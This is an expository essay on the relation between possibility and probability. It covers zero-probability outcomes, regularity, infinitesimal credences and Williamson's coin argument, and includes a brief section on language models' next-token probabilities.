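# Possibility and probability: why a zero-probability outcome can be possible, and what this means for attributing beliefs to machine learning systems

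## What do "possible" and "probable" mean?

Something is possible if nothing of the relevant kind rules it out, whether logic, the laws of nature or the available evidence. Its probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures its weight relative to the alternatives. Philosophers have studied possibility since Aristotle, but the mathematics of probability is much younger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces it to letters about games of chance that Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged in seventeenth-century France.

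People have tried to merge the two notions ever since. According to Shaffer's *Probability and Tempered Modal Eliminativism* (2004), Leibniz held that probability is degree of possibility, while the Victorian logician John Venn wanted to replace all talk of possibility with talk of probability. The simplest games of chance show why either merger looks attractive.

### One roll of a die

The sample space is the set of all outcomes that the model allows. For one roll of an ordinary die, it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is a set of these outcomes. For example, "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}, and it occurs if the number rolled is in that set. The six outcomes give 64 events, including the whole sample space, which must occur, and the empty set, which cannot occur because it contains no outcomes.

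A probability measure P gives each event a number. For a fair die, P(1) is 1/6 and P(even) is 3/6. Not every assignment of numbers qualifies, and the standard rules come from the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published them in German in 1933. As Kolmogorov put them in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English translation, no event has a negative probability, the whole sample space has probability 1, and if A and B have no outcome in common, then

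P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Probabilities can be added this way only if the events cannot occur together. "Odd" and "less than 4" each have probability 1/2, but "odd or less than 4" does not have probability 1, because the outcomes 1 and 3 belong to both events and addition counts them twice. Subtracting the overlap of 2/6 gives 4/6.

Countable additivity extends the addition rule from two events to an infinite list of events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, no two of which overlap. The probability that one of them occurs is the sum of all their probabilities. A single roll doesn't need this extension, because at most six non-overlapping events can contain any of the six outcomes. The extension is needed if the player keeps rolling until a six appears. The probability that the first six comes on roll n is (5/6)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/6, so countable additivity implies that the probability of ever rolling a six is 1/6 + 5/36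 + 25/216 + …, which equals 1.

Mathematicians mostly take this rule for granted, but it is harder to justify than the others. Kolmogorov presented the restriction to models that obey it as an arbitrary choice. Vovk (2026) notes in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that Kolmogorov also admitted the rule's empirical meaning is "almost impossible to elucidate".

Anyone building a probability model has to judge which outcomes are possible before assigning probabilities to them. Kolmogorov's instruction was to include in the sample space every variant "which we regard a priori as possible", even though some of them might never occur. If someone models a die roll with six outcomes, the model contains no event in which the die comes to rest on an edge against a table leg, so that event has no probability in the model, rather than probability zero.

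### Kinds of possibility

"Possible" has several senses, and a sentence that uses the word can be true in one sense and false in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten uses of "cannot", which range from claims about the laws of nature to claims about the rules of chess. Four senses matter here.

Logical possibility is the broadest kind: something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. It is logically possible for a die to hover above the table, but not for it to both show a six and not show a six. Something is physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature. A signal that travels faster than light is logically possible but physically impossible.

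Metaphysical possibility concerns what could have been the case, regardless of what anyone knows. For example, you could have got up later today. But if the philosopher Saul Kripke was right about such cases, gold could not have had atomic number 78, because having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold. A lookalike whose atoms had one proton fewer would be a different substance.

Finally, something is epistemically possible if a given body of knowledge or evidence does not rule it out. A detective who concludes that Fred cannot be the killer means that the evidence rules him out, not that he would have been unable to do it if he had chosen to. A colleague who has seen less of the evidence may still have to treat Fred as a suspect.

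Something can be possible in either of the last two senses without being possible in the other. Before anyone had determined gold's atomic number, nobody had grounds to rule out 78, so it was epistemically possible that gold had that number, although on Kripke's view it was metaphysically impossible. Conversely, for someone who looks out of the window and sees rain, dry weather is epistemically impossible but metaphysically possible, because the day could have been dry.

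Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, rejects this four-way division. He recognises only logical possibility and what he calls empirical possibility, which covers whatever the evidence positively supports to some extent. In his view, the claim about gold merely records how people use the word "gold". He also argues that possibility can't be derived from ignorance, since a proposition isn't empirically possible just because nothing in the evidence counts against it. This is a serious objection to loose uses of "might". But the four-way division is still the usual one, and readers need it to follow the disputes in this area.

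Philosophers handle all these senses with one device, the possible world. A possible world is a maximally specific way things could have been, with every detail settled. "Possibly P" is then true if P holds in some world, and "necessarily P" is true if P holds in all of them. The usual refinement is to count only the accessible worlds, which in MIT OpenCourseWare's *modal logic* are the worlds one can "get to" from this one. Different senses of "possible" correspond to different choices of accessible worlds: for physical possibility they are the worlds that obey the actual laws of nature, for epistemic possibility the worlds that the evidence leaves open. (The gold example makes trouble here. If gold with atomic number 78 was once epistemically possible, then some epistemically possible worlds are not ways things could have been, and the stock of worlds has to be larger than it first seemed.)

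Accessibility also explains how something can be possibly possible without being possible. A chess player whose king is in check cannot castle on this move, but may be able to block the check now and castle on the next move. If "accessible" means "one move away", castling is not possible from the present position, but it is possible from a position that is itself accessible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out the received view that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, just as an event in probability theory is a set of outcomes. The six outcomes of a die roll are in effect very crude worlds, each of which settles only which face is up. "Possibly even" is true because some of the six outcomes are even, and "necessarily below seven" is true because all of them are below seven.

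### Kinds of probability

"Probable" is no less ambiguous. Suppose a cheat has loaded a die so that it lands on six half the time. The chance of a six on the next roll is 1/2. Chance is objective probability, a feature of the die and the throw that does not depend on what anyone thinks. A newcomer who takes the die to be fair has a credence of 1/6 in a six, where credence is an agent's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. One traditional way to measure it is through betting: the newcomer would regard one euro as a fair price for a ticket that pays six euros if a six comes up. (Believing outright that the die will not land on six is a further matter.)

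Suppose a third person has watched 300 rolls and counted 150 sixes. This evidence strongly supports a figure near 1/2, which is the evidential probability of a six for anyone who has it. If she sticks to 1/6, her credence differs from her evidential probability. Evidential probability can also differ from chance. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1.

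Kolmogorov offered two principles that connect the chance of an event with what one can observe. If the experiment is repeated many times, one can be practically certain that the proportion of trials in which the event occurs will be close to its probability. If the probability is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not occur in a single trial. Vovk points out that both principles have an unstated condition, that the event must be chosen beforehand. Ten rolls of a fair die can produce 60,466,176 different sequences, all equally improbable, and one of them must occur. The second principle allows a player to disregard a sequence named in advance, but it does not make that sequence impossible in any of the senses above.

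### Two bridge principles

Two principles would tie possibility to probability. The first is that whatever is possible has probability above zero. The second is the converse, that whatever has probability above zero is possible. If both were true, Venn could have had what he wanted, at least for the word "possible", which would apply exactly when the probability is above zero.

For the fair die, an event is possible exactly when its probability is greater than zero. An event is possible in this model if it contains at least one outcome, and each outcome has probability 1/6, so every possible event has probability 1/6 or more. That covers 63 of the 64 events. The remaining event is the empty set, which is impossible. It shares no outcome with the whole sample space, and adding it to the sample space leaves the total probability at 1, so by the addition rule its probability must be zero. Most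 people learn about probability from dice, coins and cards, where possibility and positive probability always match, so it is no surprise that they treat "probability zero" and "impossible" as synonyms.

Even for dice, however, the second principle holds more generally than the first. The argument about the empty set uses only Kolmogorov's rules, so it works in every model that obeys them. The argument for the first principle also needed each face to have probability 1/6. Kolmogorov required only that the probabilities of the outcomes be non-negative and sum to one, so a model can give the face 1 probability zero and each of the other faces 1/5. A roll of 1 still counts as possible in that model, because it is in the sample space and the mathematics has no other test of possibility. Kolmogorov noted that an impossible event has probability zero "but the converse is not true". Shaffer goes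 further and argues that the first principle fails on every interpretation of probability. Its defenders often treat it as a requirement on rational credences, which they call regularity.

Both principles also assume that the kind of probability matches the kind of possibility. A chemist who does not yet know the atomic number of gold might reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is 78. If Kripke is right, that is a positive probability for a metaphysical impossibility, but it hardly refutes the second principle, because credence should be paired with epistemic possibility. Similarly, chance should be paired with physical possibility. Many apparent counterexamples disappear when probability and possibility are paired this way.

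One proposal deliberately gives up the second principle. Norton allows an optional probability threshold below which a proposition no longer counts as empirically possible, and gives 0.001 as an example. Ten tosses of a fair coin all land tails with probability 1/1,024, just under that threshold, so by this convention ten tails in a row is not possible. The convention suits ordinary speech, but applied strictly it also rules out each of the other 1,023 exact sequences, even though one of the 1,024 must occur. That seems a good reason to distinguish "impossible" from "extremely improbable".

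Even where both principles hold, probability contains information that possibility lacks. The fair die and the cheat's die can land on the same faces, so a list of possible outcomes does not distinguish them. Anyone who wants to derive probabilities from possibilities, as Leibniz did, must first treat possibility as a matter of degree. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classical definition of probability ran into this difficulty because it counts "equally possible" cases. Critics objected that possibility does not come in degrees, and that the definition is circular if "equally possible" just means "equally probable".

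### Language models

Some machines now routinely output probabilities. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure changes slightly to make the network's output fit a set of examples better. A language model is a neural network that takes text, encoded as numbers, and returns one number for each token (a word or word fragment) in a fixed vocabulary. A final step, the softmax function, converts these into positive numbers that sum to one.

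The output is therefore a probability distribution, in the same sense as the fair die's six probabilities of 1/6. The vocabulary is the sample space, and the outcome is the next token. Given the text "The die came up", a model might assign 0.3 to "six", 0.1 to "one" and tiny amounts to thousands of words that make no sense there. A separate procedure then picks a token, often by a random draw from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The 0.3 is the probability of the word "six" given the words before it, not the probability that a fair die lands on six, which is 1/6.

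## Can an outcome with probability zero happen?

A modeller can choose to give one face of a die probability zero or 1/6, but has much less choice with some infinite sample spaces. In the most familiar of these, every outcome has probability zero, yet one occurs whenever someone runs the experiment. Textbooks usually conclude that an outcome with probability zero can happen. This conclusion is hard to avoid, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics alone.

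### A random point and an endless run of heads

Suppose a device picks a real number from 0 to 1 with unlimited precision and favours no part of the interval. In the uniform model of this device, the sample space contains every number from 0 to 1, and the probability that the pick falls in a given stretch is the length of that stretch. For example, the pick lands between 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.3.

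The probability of picking exactly 0.5 is zero. That number lies between 0.49 and 0.51, a range with probability 0.02, so its own probability is at most 0.02. It also lies between 0.499 and 0.501, so its probability is at most 0.002. Narrower ranges bring this upper limit as close to zero as we like, so the probability must be zero. The same reasoning applies to every other number in the interval, but the device has to pick one of them. As StatLect's *Zero-probability events* points out, the outcome that occurs therefore always has probability zero. An event with probability zero is called a null event.

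The second example is a fair coin tossed forever. Each outcome is an infinite sequence of heads and tails, and one such sequence is heads every time. Velleman (2009) calculated its probability in an answer on the website AskPhilosophers. The first n tosses all land heads with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for twenty tosses. Endless heads requires the first n tosses to land heads for every n, so its probability cannot exceed 1/2ⁿ for any n and must be zero. The same argument gives probability zero to strict alternation between heads and tails, and to whatever sequence the coin actually produces.

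The two examples are closely related. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, an infinite sequence of tosses gives the binary digits of a number from 0 to 1. The first toss determines which half of the interval the number is in, the second determines which quarter, and so on.

A null event can also contain infinitely many outcomes. The fractions between 0 and 1 form an endless list (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, …), and each has probability zero. By countable additivity, the probability that the device picks a fraction is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is zero. The device therefore picks an irrational number with probability 1, or "almost surely", as mathematicians say.

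### Why most of the outcomes must be null

Choosing different probabilities would not help much. In any model, at most countably many outcomes can have positive probability, where "countably many" means that we can list them as a first, a second, a third and so on.

The proof uses the fact that at most n outcomes can have probability 1/n or more, since the probabilities of n + 1 such outcomes would add up to at least (n + 1)/n, which is greater than 1. For example, at most two outcomes can have probability 1/2 or more. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n (0.0003 is greater than 1/4,000, for example). So one can go through n = 1, 2, 3, … and at each step list the outcomes with probability 1/n or more that are not yet on the list. Each step adds finitely many outcomes, and every outcome with positive probability is on the list after some step.

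No such list can contain every infinite sequence of tosses. Given any list, we can construct a missing sequence by making its first toss the opposite of the first toss in the first sequence, its second toss the opposite of the second toss in the second sequence, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one toss. There are therefore uncountably many sequences, and all but countably many of them must have probability zero, whatever the coin. For example, a two-headed coin gives endless heads probability 1 and every other sequence probability zero.

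Each point in the interval from 0 to 1 has probability zero, and the whole interval has probability 1. These facts are consistent because, as StatLect explains, the probabilities of the points can't be added up. The addition rule covers finitely many non-overlapping events, or an infinite list of them, and the points of the interval can't all be put in a list. Probability in the uniform model comes from length, and a line one metre long likewise consists of points that have no length. If someone cuts the interval into n equal pieces, each piece has probability 1/n and the total is 1, however large n is, but the pieces never become points. The number of points doesn't determine the probability either. Doubling pairs each number from 0 to 0.5 with exactly one number from 0 to 1, so the half-interval has as many points as the whole but half the probability.

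Someone who names 0.5 in advance and then runs the device repeatedly should still not expect to see it. Kolmogorov seems to have thought otherwise. He wrote that an event with probability zero is practically impossible in a single trial but might well occur in a long enough series, for instance once in n trials. Vovk shows that this remark conflicts with countable additivity, which Kolmogorov introduced only in his next chapter. If the event has probability zero on each trial, the probability that it ever occurs is at most a sum of zeros, even if the trials never end. Vovk also proves that the remark can be true without countable additivity, because there is then a model in which an event has probability zero on every trial and probability 1 of happening eventually.

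### Does membership of the sample space make an outcome possible?

The argument so far assumes that every member of the sample space is a possible outcome. November (2019), in *Zero Probability*, makes this assumption explicit. The textbook claim that probability zero does not mean impossibility applies only to non-empty events. November gives three reasons for calling non-empty null events possible. The main one is that they are non-empty. Another is that "zero" sometimes approximates an infinitesimal, a positive value smaller than every ordinary positive number. The third is that on some interpretations of probability one event can have several probabilities, so an event with probability exactly zero can also have a positive probability.

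The appeal to infinitesimals doesn't show that a zero-probability event can happen, because it implies that the event's probability was never zero. The appeal to several probabilities works only if positive probability guarantees possibility, which is the second bridge principle and is itself disputed. The case therefore rests mostly on the event being non-empty, and there is a simple argument that non-emptiness is not enough to make an event possible.

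A second model could be identical to the uniform model except that its sample space omits the number 0.5. Removing one point doesn't change any lengths, so every event in the first model has the same probability in the second, once 0.5 is removed from any event that contains it. The two models therefore give the same odds, averages and predictions about long-run frequencies. But if an outcome is possible because it belongs to the sample space, then 0.5 is possible in the first model and impossible in the second, even though all their probabilities match.

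This proves that probabilities do not determine what is possible. Someone who knew the probability of every stretch of the interval would still not know whether the device can produce 0.5. Whoever chose the sample space has to supply that information, and Kolmogorov placed that choice outside the mathematics, where it is "of no importance" what the elements of the sample space represent. November is right about how people read their models. But {0.5} is non-empty because the modeller judged 0.5 to be possible, so its non-emptiness cannot be evidence for that judgement.

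The argument does not prove that null events are impossible, and in one respect it supports the textbooks. A modeller can delete 0.5, all the fractions at once, or any other null event, but never every point, because the remaining points must have a total probability of 1. So if the device always produces some exact number, and each exact number is a null event, then at least one null event is possible. The mathematics does not determine which ones are possible, so we have to look at the device. If nothing in its mechanism distinguishes 0.5 from its neighbours, it would be odd to think the device can produce them but not 0.5. Similarly, if each toss of a coin can land heads whatever came before, there is no toss at which a run of heads has to end.

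### Could null events be impossible after all?

Anyone who claims that all null events are impossible has to reject some part of that argument. Zaman (1987), in *On the impossibility of events of zero probability*, rejects a rule of logic. Zaman accepts that the device will produce some number from 0 to 1, but says of each particular number that the device will not produce it. These claims do not contradict each other in ordinary formal logic, which allows only sentences of finite length. Deriving a contradiction would take an infinitely long sentence ("it will be this number, or that one, or …") and a rule that such a sentence is true only if one of its parts is. Zaman declines to adopt the rule. He adds that the position is quite natural, since people are prepared to say of any number named in advance that it will not come up, even in an endless series of repetitions.

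The difficulty comes when the device stops at a number x. Zaman still denies that the result is x and says instead that it lies within ε of x, for every positive ε. But x is the only number that lies within every positive distance of x. Zaman therefore has to refuse a second inference, from an ordinary list of statements (the result is within 1/2 of x, within 1/3, within 1/4 and so on) to the conclusion that the result is x. He has shown that one can deny the possibility of null events without formal contradiction, but it is harder to see how everything he asserts could be true together.

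A more thorough approach removes individual outcomes and starts with events and the operations "and", "or" and "not" that combine them. Mathematicians call this structure a Boolean algebra. One way to get one is to start from sets and treat two events as the same if they differ only by a null event. The stretch from 0.2 to 0.4 is then the same event with or without its endpoints, and "exactly 0.5" is the same event as the empty one. Kappos considered this the natural foundation for probability theory, and Kolmogorov also worked with structures of this kind in *Complete metric Boolean Algebras* (1995), the English version of a 1948 paper. In this approach, an event is null only if it is impossible, and the models with and without 0.5 become the same. But since there are no longer any individual outcomes, nobody can ask which number the device produced.

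Other critics object that nobody observes an exact number. In *Does a Probability of 1 Really mean a Dead Cert*, an online discussion, one participant asks how anyone would check that a draw was exactly 0.5, since this would take infinite precision. Pogge (2007), answering a question about whether two people could have exactly the same height, notes that the probability of a match falls by a factor of ten with each refinement of the measurement but always stays positive. An instrument that reads to three decimal places has about a thousand possible readings, each with a probability of about 1/1,000, so under the uniform model its readings are like rolls of a die with about a thousand faces. MathPages' *Zeno and Uncertainty* compares the puzzle of a dart that must land on some exact point with Zeno's arguments against motion, and questions the idealised physical premises behind both.

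This is a good reason to doubt that anyone has ever observed a null event of this kind, but it gives little reason to call such events impossible, because the dart may have an exact position that no instrument can determine. If physical quantities do not have exact values, the uniform model is an idealisation, and whether the device can produce exactly 0.5 is a question only about that idealisation. The coin is slightly different because anyone can read each toss, but no one ever reaches the end of the sequence. Observation could therefore show that the coin does not land heads forever, but could never confirm that it does.

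### Venn's reduction

If probabilities do not determine what is possible, Venn's project of replacing talk of possibility with talk of probability faces a problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), Venn complained that logicians had worked on "possible" and "necessary" for centuries without reaching anything satisfactory, and argued that a numerical scale could replace these terms and be more precise. On this scale, "necessary" would mean probability 1 and "possible" would mean a probability above 0. The proposal appeals to empiricists, who distrust claims about what might have been but can hardly do science without probabilities.

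Shaffer replies with a case for each interpretation of probability. If probabilities are credences, the usual argument for obeying the probability rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A credence of zero in a possible event does not lead to a certain loss. Someone with that credence would give away a ticket that pays one euro if the event occurs, which is a bad bet because it can lose and cannot win, but it loses only if the event occurs. If probabilities are frequencies, the decay of an electron has probability zero because electrons never decay, although their decay involves no contradiction. If probabilities measure how far the evidence supports a hypothesis, a steady-state universe may have probability zero given that the night sky is dark, but it is still logically possible.

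The last two cases are weaker objections than they seem, because they compare a probability that depends on physical facts or evidence with logical possibility, which depends on neither. An electron's decay has zero chance, but if the laws of nature forbid it, it is also physically impossible. A follower of Venn could therefore settle for reducing only physical possibility to probability. Shaffer's cases do count against Venn himself, who on Shaffer's reading wanted to reduce logical possibility as well.

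Venn's own theory of probability provides a better counterexample. Shaffer credits him with founding the frequency interpretation, on which an event's probability is the limit of the proportion of trials in which it occurs, as the trials go on forever. Suppose a coin lands tails on the first toss and heads on every later one. After n tosses the proportion of tails is 1/n, which tends to zero, so tails has probability zero. But the coin did land tails, so tails is possible in every sense that Venn could have wanted to reduce to probability.

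### Impossible outcomes with a positive chance

Kolmogorov's rules do not guarantee the second bridge principle, that whatever has positive probability is possible, although it seems much safer than the first. The rules give the empty event probability zero, but they do not require every outcome in the sample space to be possible. A modeller can therefore include an impossible outcome and give it positive probability, just as they can leave out a possible one.

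Salmon (2019), in *Impossible Odds*, argues that this happens all the time with metaphysical possibility. His main example is a ship built from 100 planks. Suppose the same ship could have had one or two different planks, but three would have made it another ship. A fair wheel decides which of three plans the builders follow: use the original planks, replace two of them, or replace three. The wheel selects the original planks. An onlooker who knows the plans but not the result then sees the finished ship and names it Woody.

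For the onlooker, the chance that the builders used three replacements is 1/3, and it is certain that Woody is the ship they built. If the builders used three replacements and Woody is the ship they built, it follows logically that Woody contains three replacement planks. Salmon relies on what he calls Monotonicity, the principle that a statement has at least as great a chance as any statement that logically entails it. So the chance that Woody contains three replacements is at least 1/3. Yet Woody has all its original planks and, by assumption, could not have had three replacements. Salmon finds the same pattern on a roulette wheel with covered labels. The ball lands on 26, which could not have been prime, yet there is a positive chance that *that number* is prime, since 11 of the 38 numbers on the wheel are.

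Not everyone accepts this. Boris Kment, a philosopher whose argument Salmon discusses, finds the bridge principle more compelling than Salmon's assumptions about ships and uses it to argue against them. A referee proposed basing Monotonicity on metaphysical possibility instead of logical entailment. The sentence "Woody contains three replacements" would then have a 1/3 chance of being true, while what it states would have no chance at all. Salmon answers that the remaining two plans would have to share the whole probability, so a metaphysical fact unrelated to the wheel would raise the chance of Woody's having its original planks to 1/2. Daniel Nolan suggests that "that number is prime" has a chance of 11/38 while "26 is prime" has no chance value, not even zero, but Salmon regards these as a single proposition.

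The kind of probability involved matters more, though. By the time the onlooker meets Woody, the wheel has stopped and the ship is built. If chance is a feature of the wheel and the ship, independent of what anyone knows, the outcome is no longer a matter of chance. The 1/3 describes the onlooker's evidence, and Salmon grants that chance as he understands it is "largely epistemic". But evidential probability should be paired with epistemic possibility, and for the onlooker it *is* epistemically possible that Woody contains three replacements. With that pairing, the second bridge principle holds for both the ship and the roulette wheel.

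One of Salmon's cases is harder to answer this way, because it concerns a roll that has not yet happened. Philosophers often use "actually" as a label for the real world, so that "actually, the next roll is a three" is true in every possible world if the next roll really is a three, and false in every possible world otherwise. If the next roll is not a three, then "actually, the next roll is a three" is metaphysically impossible. But "the next roll is a three" has a chance of 1/6 and logically entails "actually, the next roll is a three", so by Monotonicity the impossible statement has a chance of at least 1/6. A defender of the bridge principle has to reject Monotonicity for such sentences or deny that they have chances. Either reply is a real concession, though neither seems outrageous for a word with such an artificial meaning.

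### Undecided mathematics

Credence provides simpler examples. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit and knows no shortcut should presumably have a credence of about 1/10 in this claim, and the same credence in the corresponding claim for each of the other nine digits. Exactly one of the ten claims is true and the rest are mathematically impossible, so this sensible person has positive credence in nine impossible claims.

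The standard rules of probability forbid a credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 7. If A entails B, then the probability of B is at least that of A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a person who obeys the rules must be at least as sure of the digit as of that sum. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces a credence of zero. The rules therefore allow no uncertainty about mathematics, and they require everyone to already know the consequences of what they know. Garrabrant and colleagues credit several writers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, with suggesting that the rule should apply only once someone has proved that A entails B. They point out that this permits a credence of 1/10 before the proof but doesn't explain why it should be 1/10 and not 9/10.

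Their answer treats credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The prices must not let any trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy, and risks only a limited amount, make unlimited profits. If the market priced "this digit is a 7" at 90 cents for digit after digit, a trader could sell those shares each time and keep profiting as the digits came in. Prices that prevent this settle near ten cents for late digits, provided that the digits really are hard to predict. In the limit, the prices also obey the ordinary rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

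Garrabrant and colleagues call their method theoretically interesting but impractical, since it uses resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees concern the long run. The method also covers statements that can never be proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proof would price provability rather than truth. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by considering every way of calling statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not", so even a provably unprovable statement can have a positive price.

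Whether such credences violate the second bridge principle depends on what it takes to rule something out. If evidence rules out everything inconsistent with it, then any evidence rules out a false claim about π, and a person with a credence of 1/10 in that claim gives positive probability to an epistemic impossibility. The principle holds only on a more modest reading, on which a claim remains epistemically possible for someone until they have evidence against it and have done the reasoning that shows it to be false, so that calculation can rule out possibilities just as observation can.

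## Should every possibility get a probability above zero?

In the uniform model, whichever number comes up had probability zero. Many philosophers accept this as mathematics but reject it as a guide to how confident anyone should be. They hold that a rational person never has a credence of zero in something she regards as possible, a norm called regularity.

Easwaran (2014) carefully states the norm of regularity in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*. Each agent has a set of possibilities that she has not ruled out, and she may have credence 0 in a claim only if it is false in all of them. Equivalently, she may have credence 1 only in what she is certain of. The norm therefore concerns epistemic possibility, and it allows people to learn things for certain. Someone who sees a die land on four can drop her credence in a six to zero because she has ruled a six out. Some writers want a stricter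 norm, on which only logical or metaphysical impossibilities get zero. They need the further premise that no rational agent rules out anything that is possible in that sense.

### Bets, evidence and the meaning of zero

One argument for regularity extends the usual betting argument for the probability rules, which is based only on refusing bets that guarantee a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and Abner Shimony proposed a slightly stronger requirement, "strict coherence", which says that a rational person should also refuse a bet that she might lose and cannot win. Someone with zero credence in an event would be willing to give away a ticket that pays out if the event happens. If she thinks the event is possible, this violates strict coherence, because she might lose the payout and gets nothing in return.

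Easwaran replies that this argument depends on one exact price. It assumes that a person regards a bet as fair when the price equals her credence times the prize, which here is zero. He assumes only that she regards a bet as favourable at any better price. At exactly zero euros, the expected gain and loss balance, so the fact that she could lose but not win can be reason enough to keep the ticket. The usual betting argument still works under this weaker assumption, because a guaranteed loss remains guaranteed if each price changes by a small enough amount.

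David Lewis, in 1980, was more concerned with learning. He wanted a person who starts with no evidence to be able to update on anything that might turn out to be true. The usual formula for the probability of B given A divides by P(A), so it is undefined if P(A) is zero. Other accounts of conditional probability avoid the division, and Easwaran thinks they answer this argument.

Lewis's second point was that a credence of zero makes a person stubborn, because no ordinary evidence can ever raise it. If P(A) is zero, then P(A and B) is zero for any evidence B, and dividing that by a positive P(B) to get P(A given B) still gives zero.

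Suppose Ann's credence that a coin has two heads is one in a million, Bob's is zero, and both otherwise take the coin to be fair. Each time they see it land heads, Ann's odds that it has two heads double, because heads is twice as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. After 10 heads in a row her credence is about 0.001, after 20 it is about 0.51, and after 30 it is about 0.999. Bob's is still zero after a thousand. Cromwell's rule, the statisticians' name for the advice to avoid a zero credence like Bob's, comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

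Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, popularised a version of this in a 2008 essay called "0 and 1 Are Not Probabilities". He measures confidence by the logarithm of the odds. In decibels, a probability of 0.9999 is 40, 0.99999 is 50, and 1 would be infinity. Evidence adds to this total (each head adds about 3 decibels to Ann's), so no finite amount of evidence can take anyone from doubt to probability 1. The essay is a good warning about overconfidence, but its title is too strong. The probabilities of a coin landing heads and not landing heads must add up to 1, so 1 has to be a probability. Yudkowsky also recommends doubt about arithmetic, such as whether 53 is prime, whereas regularity allows certainty about it.

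Another argument for regularity is that a possible event is more likely than a contradiction, so it should have a higher probability. Easwaran suspects this is the real motive for most people who believe in regularity. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020), by Alexander Pruss, gives an example: an endless run of heads is possible, while a run in which the coins show a square circle is not. Giving both probability zero leaves out this difference.

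Easwaran agrees that probabilities alone don't distinguish a possible event with probability zero from an impossible one, but a probability model also contains a set of possibilities. We can call one event more likely than another if it has a higher probability, or if it includes every possibility in the other and at least one more. The endless run of heads contains one outcome and the square circle contains none, so the run counts as more likely even though both have probability zero.

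I think the argument from learning is persuasive in a case like Bob's, and the mathematics doesn't require him to start with a probability of zero.

In an infinite sample space, however, all but countably many outcomes must have probability zero if probabilities are real numbers, so a defender of regularity needs another kind of number.

### Infinitesimals

Mathematicians used infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number, for centuries without a rigorous theory of them. Abraham Robinson supplied one in the 1960s with the hyperreals, a number system that contains both the real numbers and infinitesimals.

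Easwaran explains why such a system must exist. The argument starts with every true sentence about the real numbers that mentions only numbers, never sets of numbers. It then adds a new name, c, along with the sentence "c is greater than 0" and, for every positive real number r, the sentence "c is less than r". Any finite number of these sentences can be true together of the ordinary real numbers, because c can stand for a positive number smaller than the finitely many values of r they mention. The compactness theorem of logic then guarantees a structure in which all the sentences are true at once. In that structure, c, 2c and c² are infinitesimal, 1/c is infinitely large, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic still hold.

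Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed allowing credences to be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. The proof that at most countably many outcomes can have positive probability then fails, because it assumes that every positive probability is at least 1/n for some such n. Bernstein and Wattenberg had shown in 1969 that every number from 0 to 1 can have the same infinitesimal probability while the probability of each interval remains infinitely close to its length.

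The main drawback is the loss of countable additivity, since an infinite list of infinitesimals has no sum in general. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011), by Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers, gives up countable additivity and presents the best-developed theory of this kind. The theory allows a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1, 2, 3, .... The standard rules forbid such a lottery because the tickets' probabilities must add up to one, but they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were the same positive real number. In the theory, each ticket has probability 1/α, where α is the infinite number of tickets. For an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, the theory still gives any particular result on n chosen tosses a probability of exactly 1/2ⁿ.

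Infinitesimals are less help with Lewis's argument about stubbornness. If Bob's credence in the two-headed coin is infinitesimal instead of zero, thirty heads multiply his odds by about a billion, but a billion times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. Easwaran proves more generally that evidence with an ordinary positive probability can never raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one. As practical advice, Cromwell's rule therefore requires a credence that is a real number above zero rather than an infinitesimal.

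### Williamson's coin

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that an endless run of heads has probability zero even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. The standard calculation also gives zero, but it assumes that probabilities are real numbers, which his opponents deny. Williamson's argument does not rely on that assumption.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second, forever. Let H₁ be the event that every toss lands heads, and H₂ the event that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. Let x be the probability of H₁.

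1. H₁ occurs exactly when the first toss lands heads and H₂ occurs.
2. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so P(H₁) = ½ × P(H₂).
3. H₁ and H₂ are events of the same kind. Each is an endless run of heads with one fair coin at one-second intervals, and they differ only in when the run starts. So P(H₁) = P(H₂).
4. Therefore x = x/2, and the only solution is x = 0.

The last step holds for hyperreals too, because no infinitesimal equals half of itself.

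Williamson added a second coin to make the third step more vivid. It is just like the first, but its tosses begin when the first coin is tossed for the second time. An endless run of heads with the second coin should be as probable as H₁, because it shouldn't matter when someone starts tossing. It should also be as probable as H₂, because the two runs of tosses happen at the same times. So H₁ and H₂ should be equally probable.

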